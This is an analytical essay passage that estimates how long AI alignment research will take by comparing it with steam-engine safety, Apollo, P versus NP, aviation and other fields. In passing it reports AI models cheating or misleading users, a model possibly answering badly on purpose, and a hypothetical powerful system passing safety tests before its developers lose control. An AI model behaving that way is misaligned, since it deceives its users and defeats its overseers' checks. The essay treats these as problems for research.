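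Mittelstadt was writing about AI ethics in general, and his point about methods applies even more strongly to alignment. A doctor who accepts that a patient may refuse treatment already knows how to stop treating them, but a developer who decides that a model should never deceive its users still has to find a way to train it not to and check that the training worked. Bioethicists never had to solve a problem like that, so their 19 or 26 years include no time for it.

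## Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP: comparing effort instead of years

The comparisons with cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics all use calendar years. But fifty researchers do far less work in a year than five thousand, so a field may have matured slowly because it was small. Some people therefore compare alignment with past projects by the amount of work involved, usually measured in person-years. A person-year is one person working full time for a year.

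Counting effort also allows comparisons with projects that aren't research fields, such as the Moon landings. People can still argue over which comparison to use, because the best-known set ranges in difficulty from "trivial" to "impossible".

### Olah's scale

The comparisons with steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP come from a graph posted on Twitter by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the internal workings of neural networks. The horizontal axis shows how hard it might be to align very capable AI, with points labelled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo was the US programme that put people on the Moon. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Curves show how likely different groups think each level of difficulty is. Anthropic's curve peaks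 between steam engine and Apollo, with a smaller peak near impossible.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger places his estimate close to that curve. He considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect, he writes, the problem would be trivial or steam-engine-sized, and he expects they would manage it. But he thinks it "still very possible" that alignment is as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

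His reason is that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. People can still review what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable, but that may not work for systems smarter than they are. The models that have misbehaved so far have mostly revealed it, for instance by writing out their bad intentions while reasoning. Developers have also done little training on long tasks, such as running a business, that reward a system for gathering money and influence. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that such training would be catastrophic, and it is still the danger that worries him most.

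### Turning the labels into person-years

Hubinger's answer places alignment on a scale without units. In the LessWrong post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Roger Dearnaley (2026), who has followed the field since 2009, tried to supply the units by having language models roughly estimate the work behind each label. Versions of Anthropic's Claude produced the historical figures, and both Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT estimated the work on alignment.

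| Project | Work included | Person-years | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | Safety work only | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | All research and engineering | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 |
| P versus NP | Mathematics, including a guess at what remains | 6,000–60,000 | 55 so far |
| Alignment so far | Safety and alignment work of all kinds | 3,600–27,000 | 25 |

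The count of person-years spent on steam engines runs from around 1700 to around 1900, when engines had become reasonably safe. Claude estimated 100–300 person-years for early inventors, 500–1,200 for the scientists who developed thermodynamics, and 2,000–8,000 for safety engineering and codes. Boiler inspectors account for most of the total, at 10,000–20,000 person-years.

These numbers are shaky. Claude's note gives 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years. If their number had been constant, that would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, so the estimate holds only if there were far fewer at the start. The end date is also on the early side. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and American engineers did not publish their first national boiler code until 1915.

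More importantly, inspectors did not do research. If we leave them out, steam-engine safety took only about 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, and alignment researchers may already have put in more than that.

For rocketry, Dearnaley counted all the engineering, both because safety is hard to separate from the rest of a rocket programme and because he wanted the scale to span a wide range. The Apollo figure is 110 to 250 times the steam-engine figure, and some of that gap comes from counting more kinds of work. About 97% of the rocketry total falls in the NASA years (1958 to 1972). The pioneers who worked out the theory between 1903 and 1945 needed only about 300 person-years.

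Claude estimated that mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP since Stephen Cook posed it 55 years ago. To estimate the total effort needed to settle the question, Dearnaley had to guess how much of the work they have done. His totals imply between a tenth and a half, and he admits the guess is very arbitrary. Mathematicians have shown that three general approaches cannot settle the question, but nobody can tell whether that is half of the work or a hundredth.

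Even with a guess that loose, Olah's ranking of P versus NP above Apollo is odd, because P versus NP may take about as much work as making steam engines safe. Dearnaley concludes that the scale measures the amount of work only up to Apollo. Beyond that, it measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking, which a government cannot get by hiring more people.

Dearnaley's count for alignment begins in 2001 with "Creating Friendly AI" and includes anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on AI safety, in proportion to that time. The language models made six estimates on this basis, which together spanned 3,500 to 26,000 person-years. He then added some research on how neural networks learn, which gave a range of 3,600 to 27,000, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. Two of ChatGPT's estimates were so much higher than Claude's that he considered whether one of the models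 was deliberately giving bad answers.

A simpler check is possible, because most of the estimates start from the same survey. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He found that the technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. If they had always grown at that rate, their work up to the end of 2025 would add up to

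600 / (1 − 1/1.21) ≈ 3,500 person-years.

This is close to the bottom of Dearnaley's range, and it leaves out policy work, which is not alignment research. McAleese probably missed people. He estimated each organisation's size from its website, LinkedIn and its publications, and listed only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI. One reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for earlier years in the new survey, and suggested that the true numbers could be 50 to 100% higher. But McAleese also used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which inflates the figures for the early years. For technical work alone, a figure in the lower half of Dearnaley's range seems most likely.

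### How much work is left

Dearnaley's gut feeling is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% if one ignores detailed routine work like that of the boiler inspectors. He is fairly certain that it is not 40% done. He reached these estimates by going through the field's old worries one by one. Some no longer apply to language models, which turned out to understand human values well, and researchers have made real progress on others, mostly in the last five years.

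Dividing the work so far by the share done gives a total. The smallest total is 3,600 / 0.2 = 18,000 person-years, about the same as steam-engine safety. The largest is 27,000 / 0.1 = 270,000 person-years, which is 9 to 18 times as much as steam-engine safety but less than a tenth of Apollo.

The low end of that range is too low for a fair comparison, because the 20% figure excludes routine work and the steam-engine total includes it. If both totals include routine work, alignment needs at least 36,000 person-years, more than the highest estimate for steam engines. If both exclude it, alignment needs 18,000 to 135,000 person-years and steam engines 2,600 to 9,500, so alignment takes roughly two to fifty times as much work. Dearnaley concludes that alignment is probably more work than steam-engine safety and less than Apollo. If his percentages are right, the comparison with steam engines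 is better supported than the overlap at 18,000 person-years suggests.

The percentages are the weakest part of the calculation. If Hubinger is right that developers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems, we can learn little from their recent successes about how much work remains. If alignment is 1% done, the same division gives 360,000 to 2.7 million person-years, which is close to the effort spent on Apollo. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, a finer version of Olah's scale, adds that the problem may get harder as AI systems improve. It places GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, between levels two and three, and suggests that the next model could need methods from level five. Then the share of the work done could fall even while researchers make progress.

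Dearnaley also compared the three efforts at the same stage. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and most of thermodynamics but still had at least three-quarters of the detailed work ahead. He thinks it would be rather optimistic to say the same of alignment. Rocketry reached 27,000 person-years around 1954, when the US Army had a test missile that could fly 200 miles and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was at least decades away. To him, alignment looks further along than that, because investors are already betting heavily on human-level AI. This is weak evidence, since they are betting that companies can build such systems, not that anyone can align them.

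The 1954 example also shows that the share of work done can be of little use for predicting the years remaining. By these figures, less than 1% of the work on rocketry had been done, but people landed on the Moon 15 years later because the government enormously expanded the workforce.

Alignment's workforce is growing too. Dearnaley assumes it will keep growing by about 20% a year, which would multiply the accumulated work by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, in five years. Alignment would then be 25% done in 2031, or 50% if AI systems can take over the routine work under supervision. He hopes human-level AI is at least five years away and wants alignment finished by the time it arrives, so he concludes that the field is very likely not on track. Growth of 50% a year would raise those figures to 40% and 80%. He thinks this growth is feasible with more money for training, since applications to MATS, a programme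 that trains new safety researchers, rose from 460 in summer 2023 to more than 1,220 a year later. Because even that would leave alignment unfinished, he also wants governments to pause AI development to allow more time.

The person-years play no part in this forecast. If a fraction p of the work is done and the field has been growing at a steady rate g, the time left is

ln(1/p) / ln(1 + g).

Doubling every headcount leaves the forecast unchanged. At 20% annual growth, a field that is 10% done needs about 13 more years, and a field that is 20% done needs about nine. The forecast therefore depends entirely on the growth rate and a gut feeling about how much of the work is done.

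Person-years do matter to a forecaster who would rather rely on finished projects than on Dearnaley's intuition. The next table gives the year in which work on alignment would match each total, starting from 10,000 person-years in 2026 and assuming 20% growth. It treats a person-year in 1850 as equal to one today, which is doubtful.

| Total to match | Person-years | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 2028–2032 |
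| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000 | already passed, or up to 2036 |
| Alignment, if 10–20% done | 50,000–100,000 | 2035–2039 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 2058 |

With steady growth, large differences in effort become much smaller differences in dates, because each tenfold increase in the work adds only about 13 years. The dates still span three decades, so comparing effort does not remove the disagreement about timing. The Apollo date is also hard to believe, because meeting it would require about 640,000 workers in the field by 2058, compared with some 400,000 on the Apollo programme.

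### Whether more researchers shorten the wait

All these dates assume that twice as many people do twice as much useful work in a year. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would need much more than a quarter of the time.

He illustrates this with a made-up case in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into separate pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. Four people can work on these pieces at once, but adding people cannot shorten any of them. If W is the total work, N the number of researchers and S the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, the project takes at least as long as the larger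 of W/N and S. With 1,000 researchers, W/N is one year, but the project still takes 25 years.

Soares bases this partly on experience. He says researchers who can see how to open a promising direction nearly always open a new one, so Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth did not speed each other up. He says assistants might double a leader's pace, but his attempts to get several leaders to work in one direction failed. He also draws on the history of mathematics and physics, where a generation often had to grow up with half-right concepts before someone could replace those concepts. A reader replied with the 30-to-40-year rule of thumb and could think of no group that had matured faster.

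More researchers would help somewhat even if nobody cooperated. If some research directions take much less time than others, trying more of them raises the chance that someone picks a fast one. Soares grants this but expects the gain to be small. Another reader pointed out that the gain could be large if a few directions are far better than the rest, though even the best would take some minimum time.

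Soares's examples are mostly theorists with their own research programmes, and he accepts that people can divide up the work of observing how current AI systems behave. Much of the work Hubinger calls for is of this kind, such as experiments on model organisms. So the objection is strongest if alignment resembles P versus NP, and much weaker if it resembles steam-engine safety. Apollo falls in between, because funding made progress very fast in the last 14 years of rocketry, but engineers by then had half a century of theory and experiment to build on.

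AI systems may also shorten the chains of dependent steps. According to 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, they proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 and solved the Navier–Stokes problem that year with about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, while P versus NP stayed open. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes for generations. They can have a computer check such a proof, but nobody has an equivalent check for a theory of alignment.

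### Steam engines could fail more than once

Hubinger expects developers to cope if alignment is only as hard as the steam engine. Michael Dickens disagrees in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, pointing out that inventors had many chances to get steam power right. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 but eventually gave up on improving it, and others made the idea practical. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle after four years of work. He left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and is said to have crashed the vehicle into a wall.

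Dickens asks the reader to imagine having Cugnot's job in 1765, but with any mistake being fatal. The designer has studied every steam pump but has never heard of brakes. Similarly, a company might successfully align a model that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then build a much more powerful one on which the same methods fail. A little tinkering would fix the methods, but the new system passes the tests that revealed its predecessor's faults, and the company loses control before it can make the changes. A company could also know what to do but skip it for fear that a competitor would overtake it.

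Several readers replied that this describes a problem harder than the steam engine. They read Olah's label as already limited to worlds where developers get repeated attempts, or where methods that work on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Another reader objected to the word "likely" in Dickens's full title, "we likely still die", arguing that developers train many smaller models before each large one, so a fatal surprise at some step can be possible without being probable. Dickens partly concedes this, putting the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10% if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over.

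The readers are probably right about what Olah meant, but Dickens's point still weakens the person-year estimates. One reader suggested replacing the labels on Olah's scale with hours of work, which is roughly what Dearnaley did. A total of hours leaves out how people learned what they needed to know. Engineers learned about boilers largely from explosions. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The following year, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company to inspect and insure boilers, and its inspectors are among those in Claude's estimate. Apollo's engineers redesigned their spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

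Alignment researchers already learn from failures in weak models, but they would have to succeed without learning from a disaster like the *Sultana* boiler explosion. So even if alignment is no harder than making boilers safe, 15,000 to 30,000 person-years may not be enough.

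## Samples of many fields

A forecaster who compares alignment with a single field or project learns how long that one took, but not whether it was typical. Flyvbjerg's method calls for a distribution of outcomes, so the forecaster needs times for many fields. People cite three figures from such attempts: 18 years, 15 to 20 years, and 30 to 40 years. Applying the sample behind the first figure to alignment gives a wait of zero, 16 or 38 years, depending on when alignment began and whether it has already reached the endpoint.

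### Ten fields that set out to build a technology

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, meaning that they no longer depend on a small group of people or funders. They chose ten fields:

- AI, up to its first funding slump in the 1970s
- fusion power
- quantum computing
- RNA vaccines
- solid-state batteries
- genetic circuits, which are engineered networks of genes
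- DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a building material
- clean meat, grown from animal cells in a laboratory
- atomically precise manufacturing, a proposal for tiny machines that would assemble products atom by atom
- strategies for engineered negligible senescence (SENS), a programme for repairing the damage that ageing causes

Snodin and Kinniment wanted well-defined fields with a clear technological goal, and favoured recent ones. They also favoured large fields, partly because information about them was easier to find. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* also describes reusable spaceflight, but they left it out of the final sample.

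For each field they recorded the year someone first deliberately worked on the technology and the year the field became self-sustaining. Eight fields became self-sustaining, after 5 (genetic circuits), 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 (clean meat) years, a median of 18. Atomically precise manufacturing and SENS had not, after 31 years in one case and 40 in the other.

The dates for clean meat and fusion took some judgement. Snodin and Kinniment chose 2013 for clean meat, when Mark Post presented a burger at a televised tasting paid for by the Google co-founder Sergey Brin. They thought the field could still have faded away in 2010, when the Dutch government had recently cut its funding. For fusion they chose 1955, roughly halfway between a false report of success in 1951 and the end of official secrecy in 1958. An error of three years matters little because the times range from 5 to 63 years.

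The starting years can matter much more. One reader suspected that the count for clean meat began when somebody first had the idea, while the count for genetic circuits began with actual work. Snodin replied that both began with actual work, since Willem van Eelen had started trying to develop clean meat in the 1950s. The rule is consistent, but it lets one early pioneer add decades to a field's total. Counting from 2005, when researchers published a plan for large-scale production, clean meat would have taken eight years and moved from the slowest field in the sample to the second fastest.

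Snodin and Kinniment also tracked 29 factors that might help a field grow, marking each as present or absent in every year, mostly from 1920 to 2020. In the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining, it usually gained funders willing to risk failure, early prototypes, practical designs and a network of researchers. A field could become self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, international competition or public awareness of the technology. A field with fewer than 13 factors was unlikely to become self-sustaining the next year, while one with more than 20 had a good chance.

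Counting factors could improve on a forecast from age alone, because it uses what is happening in the field now. But the data are limited. The pair usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, relying mostly on Wikipedia and web searches, and they had only eight successes to learn from. The person who judged the factors also chose the year the field became self-sustaining, and may have favoured a year when several factors appeared together. Snodin acknowledges this and warns against assuming that the results hold for technology fields in general.

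### What the ten fields imply for alignment

Suppose that alignment resembles these fields and is not yet self-sustaining. The two unfinished fields are censored cases, and statisticians have a standard way of including them, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It estimates S(t), the share of fields still not self-sustaining t years after they began:

S(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every time tᵢ up to t at which a field succeeded.

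Here dᵢ is the number of fields that succeeded at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that had not yet succeeded just before then. At 5 years one field in ten succeeds, so S falls to 0.9. At 16 years two of the remaining nine succeed, so S falls to 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7. It reaches 0.6 at 17 years, 0.5 at 19 and 0.3 at 26. The unfinished fields drop out of the count at 31 and 40 years. Only clean meat is left, and S falls to zero when it succeeds at 63 years. Snodin reports a mean of 31 years from this method, much longer than the 18-year median for the eight successes.

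For a field that has already waited t years, the median remaining wait is the smallest s for which S(t + s) is at most half of S(t). At 10 years, S is 0.9, and it first falls to 0.45 or below at 26 years, so the median remaining wait is 16 years. At 25 years, S is 0.5, and it doesn't fall to 0.25 until 63 years, so the median is 38 years.

| Alignment's starting year | Age in 2026 | Fields still waiting at that age | Median wait, successes only | Median wait, all ten fields |
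|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 | 9 | 9 years (2035) | 16 years (2042) |
| 2001 | 25 | 5 | 1 year (2027) | 38 years (2064) |

With all ten fields included, starting the count in 2001 instead of 2016 more than doubles the wait, because most of the fields that succeeded did so within 26 years, and most of those that had not succeeded by then were stuck. The forecast also depends heavily on the two unfinished fields. Without them, a forecaster who dates the start of alignment to 2001 would expect it to become self-sustaining next year.

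The 16-year figure is more reliable than the 38-year one. Nine fields had not yet succeeded at age 10, and the fifth of them to succeed did so at age 26, so the median further wait is 16 years whatever happens to the unfinished fields. Five fields had not yet succeeded at age 25, and the third of them could succeed at any age from 31 to 63, so the median further wait could be anything from 6 to 38 years. The estimator gives 38 because clean meat is the only field known to have succeeded after age 26, so that figure depends on when van Eelen started work.

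The wait is zero if alignment already meets the study's definition. Snodin and Kinniment look for steady funding from diverse sources, many research groups seeking it, and a clear identity, including shared basic knowledge and agreement on the main problems. Alignment probably meets the first two criteria, since competing AI companies, charities and government institutes all employ researchers. Agreement on the main problems is less clear, because these researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is. But they may agree at least as much as AI researchers did in 1956, the year Snodin and Kinniment chose for that field because a summer workshop at Dartmouth College had settled its aims.

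One reader of the study pointed out that companies could fund a field generously to influence its findings, for instance to avoid regulation. Such a field would count as self-sustaining but might be worth less than a small one funded for better reasons. This matters for alignment because AI companies pay many of the people who judge whether their models are safe.

A field can also stop being self-sustaining. Snodin notes that one could argue this happened to AI at some point between 1960 and 2000. More importantly, a self-sustaining field may be slow to reach dependable practice. Fusion research has been self-sustaining since 1955 by this measure, but nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. RNA vaccines were faster, reaching the general public 15 years after the field became self-sustaining in 2005.

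### Software technologies and the number eighteen

*Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) traced how software technologies went from first research to widespread use. It concluded that this takes about 15 to 20 years, according to *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019). The average was 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23. Riddle's 1984 article has a similar figure in its title, "The Magic Number Eighteen Plus or Minus Three".

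Redwine and Riddle divided the process into six phases:

1. Basic research: people investigate ideas and work out what the problem is.
2. Concept formulation: a research community forms and solves parts of the problem.
3. Development and extension: people try out the technology and generalise it.
4. Internal enhancement and exploration: the developers use it on real problems.
5. External enhancement and exploration: people outside the original group do the same.
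6. Popularization: companies sell well-supported versions and the number of users grows.

This result and the median of 18 years in the ten-field study don't confirm each other, because they measure different things. Snodin and Kinniment measured the time until a field could count on money and people, whereas Redwine and Riddle measured the time until practitioners took up a technology. A field could need 18 years to become self-sustaining and many more before anyone uses what it produces.

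The 17 items that Pfleeger (1998) lists from Redwine and Riddle's study are also very different kinds of things. Some are whole research areas, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a program is correct). Others are single ideas, such as structured programming, or products, such as the Unix operating system. One is a US Air Force regulation on acquiring software. A regulation can come into wide use because someone orders it, so its timing is weak evidence of how long research takes.

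Many of the technologies had not finished by 1985. Locklear gives the phase that 14 of them had reached by then, and only six were in the last one. Formal verification was still in the fifth, and the seL4 team completed their proof of an operating-system kernel 24 years later. Averaging only the finished technologies would therefore give too short a time. The study's date also limits how long any case could be. Software engineering got its name at a conference in 1968, so a technology that needed 40 years could hardly have finished by 1985.

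Redwine and Riddle would probably not have wanted anyone to use their figure for alignment. According to Locklear, they thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

A later example seems to support them as forecasters anyway. Shaw and Clements (2006), in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, applied the six phases to research on the large-scale structure of programs. They date the basic research from 1985 and popularization from 2000, and conclude that the field developed "pretty much right on schedule". But they leave out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s. In 1974 the computer scientist David Parnas observed that a software system has many structures, each serving a different purpose, which later became one of the field's central ideas. Counting from 1974 makes the time to popularization 26 years rather than 15.

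The endpoint is also slightly unclear. Shaw and Clements describe Redwine and Riddle's 15 to 20 years as the time until a technology is ready for popularization, but in a longer version of *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* they describe it as the time until the technology enters widespread use. The two points could be years apart.

Software architecture built on earlier ideas that had themselves taken 15 to 20 years to mature, such as ways of hiding a component's inner workings from the rest of a program. Two such cycles in a row would take 30 to 40 years. Alignment could follow this pattern if methods for very capable systems have to build on methods still being developed for today's models.

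A single alignment technique can spread much faster. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, went from an influential paper in 2017 to OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022. That is less than half of the shortest time Redwine and Riddle found. But models trained this way still sometimes cheat or mislead their users. As with hospital ethics committees, we can't tell much about how well something works from how many organisations adopt it.

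### The 30-to-40-year rule

The longest of the three figures comes from the reader who told Soares that new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature. The reader had watched several new academic fields develop, but named none of them and gave no dates, so nobody can check whether they included any that failed.

The reader did explain why a field should take so long to mature. The founders' ideas are so striking that they win over most of the talented young people who arrive, and these recruits spend their early careers adding details to the founders' theories. A younger generation needs at least 20 to 30 years to criticise those theories seriously or find common ground between rival founders. After 30 to 40 years the field becomes "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine research within a framework that most people in a field accept.

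This is plausible for a field whose founders disagree about basics, which Soares says is true of alignment. The ten-field study gives some reason to doubt that it holds generally. Snodin and Kinniment's definition of a self-sustaining field includes agreement on the main problems, and five of their ten fields met that definition within 19 years. But those fields had a clear technology to aim for, which probably made agreement easier. Another reader suggested quantum mechanics as a case where younger physicists discuss questions their professors had given up on, but admitted that a theory about 100 years old doesn't fit the rule very well.

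The reader also got the subtraction wrong. They put alignment's age at 10 to 15 years and concluded that it needed at least another 25 to 35, but subtracting 10 to 15 from 30 to 40 leaves 15 to 30. A forecaster who copies the conclusion adds ten years to the lower end and five to the upper end.

Even the corrected range excludes fields as quick as genetic circuits or as slow as clean meat. The rule is best treated as one experienced person's impression. It isn't outlandish, since it falls between the 25 years cryptography took to get from Diffie and Hellman to AES and the 44 years molecular biology took to produce insulin.

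### Fields that stalled

Samples of old fields tend to contain the ones that survived, because people remember those and write histories of them. Snodin says it was hard to identify fields that had made some progress but never became self-sustaining, and to find data on them. An 80% success rate among ten fields is therefore not evidence that 80% of new fields succeed.

A few more failures could greatly change the forecast. If Snodin and Kinniment had found four more fields that were still not self-sustaining after 40 years, the median wait for a field aged 10 would be more than 21 years instead of 16. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would rise to 53 years, since clean meat would again be the only known success after 26 years.

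Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy have a different selection problem. He looked for candidates mainly in histories of philanthropy, but also used colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He then chose those that seemed most similar to AI risk research as of mid-2016, and those with helpful sources. This was sensible for a funder seeking lessons about grants, but it makes the cases a poor sample for studying timing. Histories of philanthropy mostly record grants that achieved something, and a field with good sources has usually lasted long enough for someone to write about it. Similarity to AI risk research in 2016 is also a weaker reason to choose a case now that the field is much larger and better funded.

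He did include two fields that grew very slowly, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics preserves people at low temperatures after medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but companies had preserved only about 250 people by 2017. Molecular nanotechnology is another name for atomically precise manufacturing, so it appears in both samples, and a forecaster who pools them should count it once. Its founder, Eric Drexler, had promoted it since the mid-1980s, but the US government's nanotechnology programme largely excluded him and funded more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

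The simplest explanation is that neither technology was feasible enough to attract scientists. Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the whole explanation, but suggests that the advocates also made enemies. They courted the public before doing much technical work, and disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, who may be biased, scientists who froze cells and tissues professionally changed their societies' rules to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

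Snodin and Kinniment's data fit both explanations. Their two stalled fields faced opposition from mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes, whereas all eight successful fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. Both stalled fields had received at least a decade of funding from sources willing to risk failure, so funding alone was not enough. But Snodin suspects they picked these two partly because effective altruists and futurists, whose circles they knew well, talk about these fields. Those communities may be unusually drawn to ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject.

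Alignment came out of some of the same circles, and for years many AI researchers dismissed it. Its position is now much closer to that of the successful fields. Prominent machine-learning researchers such as Bengio work on it, and developers can test methods on real models instead of only describing them. It is therefore unlikely to stall for lack of people and money, as cryonics did. But fusion, which the ten-field study counts as a success, has had plenty of both and still has no working product, and alignment could get stuck in the same way.

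## Where the differences of decades come from

Forecasts based on cryptography, computer security, molecular biology and bioethics put alignment's maturity anywhere from the late 2020s to the end of the century. The four fields developed at different speeds, but much of this range comes from choices forecasters make after picking a field.

### Four fields in one table

The table shows how many years each field took to reach each milestone, counting from one starting year per field. Asterisks mark figures that people can reasonably dispute, and the main alternatives are in brackets.

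| Field and starting year | Agreed standard of success | Self-sustaining field | Dependable practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, 1949 | 35* (42) | 33 | 52* (28, 75 or more than 77) |
| Computer security, 1970 | more than 56* (13) | 18* (10) | more than 56* (39) |
| Molecular biology, 1938 | 15 | 13* (more than 52) | 44* (85) |
| Bioethics, 1966 | more than 60* (13) | 19 | 26* (more than 60) |

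Only three of the twelve figures are fairly secure. Most disputes are about whether an event meets the milestone. For example, computer security and bioethics each had an official standard after 13 years but no agreement behind it. Molecular biology had outgrown its first funder after 13 years but still had no societies of its own after 52 years.

### Changing one choice at a time

For a given field and finishing event, changing the starting year shifts a forecaster's answer by the gap between the two starts. That gap is 27 years in cryptography and, counting from the discovery of the double helix, 15 in molecular biology. It is only three years in computer security and, counting from the opening of the Hastings Center, three in bioethics.

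Alignment's own start is uncertain by 15 years, from 2001 to 2016. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first describing alignment as a separate research agenda, in works from 2011 and 2014. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and its technical agenda to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". These dates all fall within the 15-year range.

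Changing the milestone has a larger effect. Counted from the same starting date, cryptography took 33 years to become self-sustaining and 52 to reach dependable practice, a difference of 19 years. The gap between the earliest and latest milestones is 31 years in molecular biology, at least 38 in computer security and at least 41 in bioethics.

The choice of field matters about as much. The four fields took between 13 and 33 years to become self-sustaining, a spread of 20 years. The spread is at least 30 years for dependable practice and at least 45 for an agreed standard. Four fields probably understate the real variation, since the times in Snodin and Kinniment's sample ranged from 5 to 63 years.

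The answer depends most on which event counts as reaching the milestone. For every field in the table, this choice alone shifts at least one figure by more than 40 years. The next table shows the effect on alignment's date. Its first row measures cryptography from Shannon to AES and starts alignment in 2001, and each later row changes one choice.

| Choice | Years | Alignment's date |
|---|---|---|
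| Cryptography from Shannon to AES, alignment from 2001 | 52 | 2053 |
| Later starts for both: Diffie and Hellman, and 2016 | 25 | 2041 |
| Different milestone: self-sustaining field | 33 | 2034 |
| Different field: bioethics | 26 | 2027 |
| Different finishing event: DES | 28 | 2029 |
| Different finishing event: post-quantum standards | 75 | 2076 |

Two people who choose cryptography, start with Shannon and use dependable practice as the endpoint can still arrive at dates 47 years apart. Switching from cryptography to bioethics moves the date by only 26 years. Choosing later starts for both cryptography and alignment has a small effect because the changes partly cancel. Cryptography's interval shrinks by 27 years, but alignment's start moves 15 years later.

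A dispute over the finishing event is also the easiest to settle, because the right event depends on what the forecast is for. A government that wants to know when it can rely on alignment methods against capable adversaries should not accept DES as the finishing event, because its keys were too short. If a funder wants to know when the field can do without its grants, it doesn't need a date for dependable practice. People who agree on the event still have to settle which field to compare with alignment.

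### Aviation safety

Commercial aviation is easy to add as a fifth field. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that about one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident. Deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. Adding 50 years to alignment's two candidate starting years gives 2051 or 2066.

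Barak doesn't make that forecast. He concludes that AI safety will not take care of itself, since everyone in aviation badly wanted safe flights and the improvement still took decades. He also says AI is harder because its developers don't have 50 years and can't judge success by a single outcome such as a safe landing. Barak mostly assumes that the two problems are comparable, but his conclusion requires only a little similarity between them, because if strong incentives worked slowly for aircraft, they may well work slowly for a harder problem.

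Forecasting when alignment will be solved requires much more similarity than that, as well as a start and a finish, which the aviation figure lacks. Its 50 years are roughly the period for which convenient statistics exist. The series in Our World in Data's *Global aviation fatalities per million passengers*, for instance, begins in 1970, decades after the first airlines. Javier (2020), in *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)*, calculates that deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres fell 81-fold, from 3,218 in 1970 to 40 in 2019. Measured per boarding, the risk fell only 39-fold between 1968–77 and 2018–22, from 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 13.7 million, according to MIT News' *Study*. Longer flights probably explain part of the difference, because they lower the risk per kilometre even if each flight is just as dangerous.

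The risk per boarding has halved about every ten years, so the time it takes to fall by a factor F is about

10 × log₂ F years.

That is 33 years for a tenfold improvement and 66 for a hundredfold one. The data don't show whether aviation became mature at either point. Millions of people already flew routinely in 1970, so one could argue that aviation reached dependable practice before the 50 years began. The date also depends on the country. MIT News reports that the countries with the worst records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–22 as the safest group. Their rate was about 1 death per 2.2 million boardings, close to the world average around 2000.

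Navaie also compares alignment with aviation, but argues that the two are similar and says where the similarity ends. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie draws from this the principle that safety claims need stronger evidence when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. He does not apply the number to alignment, because alignment has no accident records to provide a base rate and no well-defined list of ways to fail, and its systems keep changing.

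### Alchemy and chemistry

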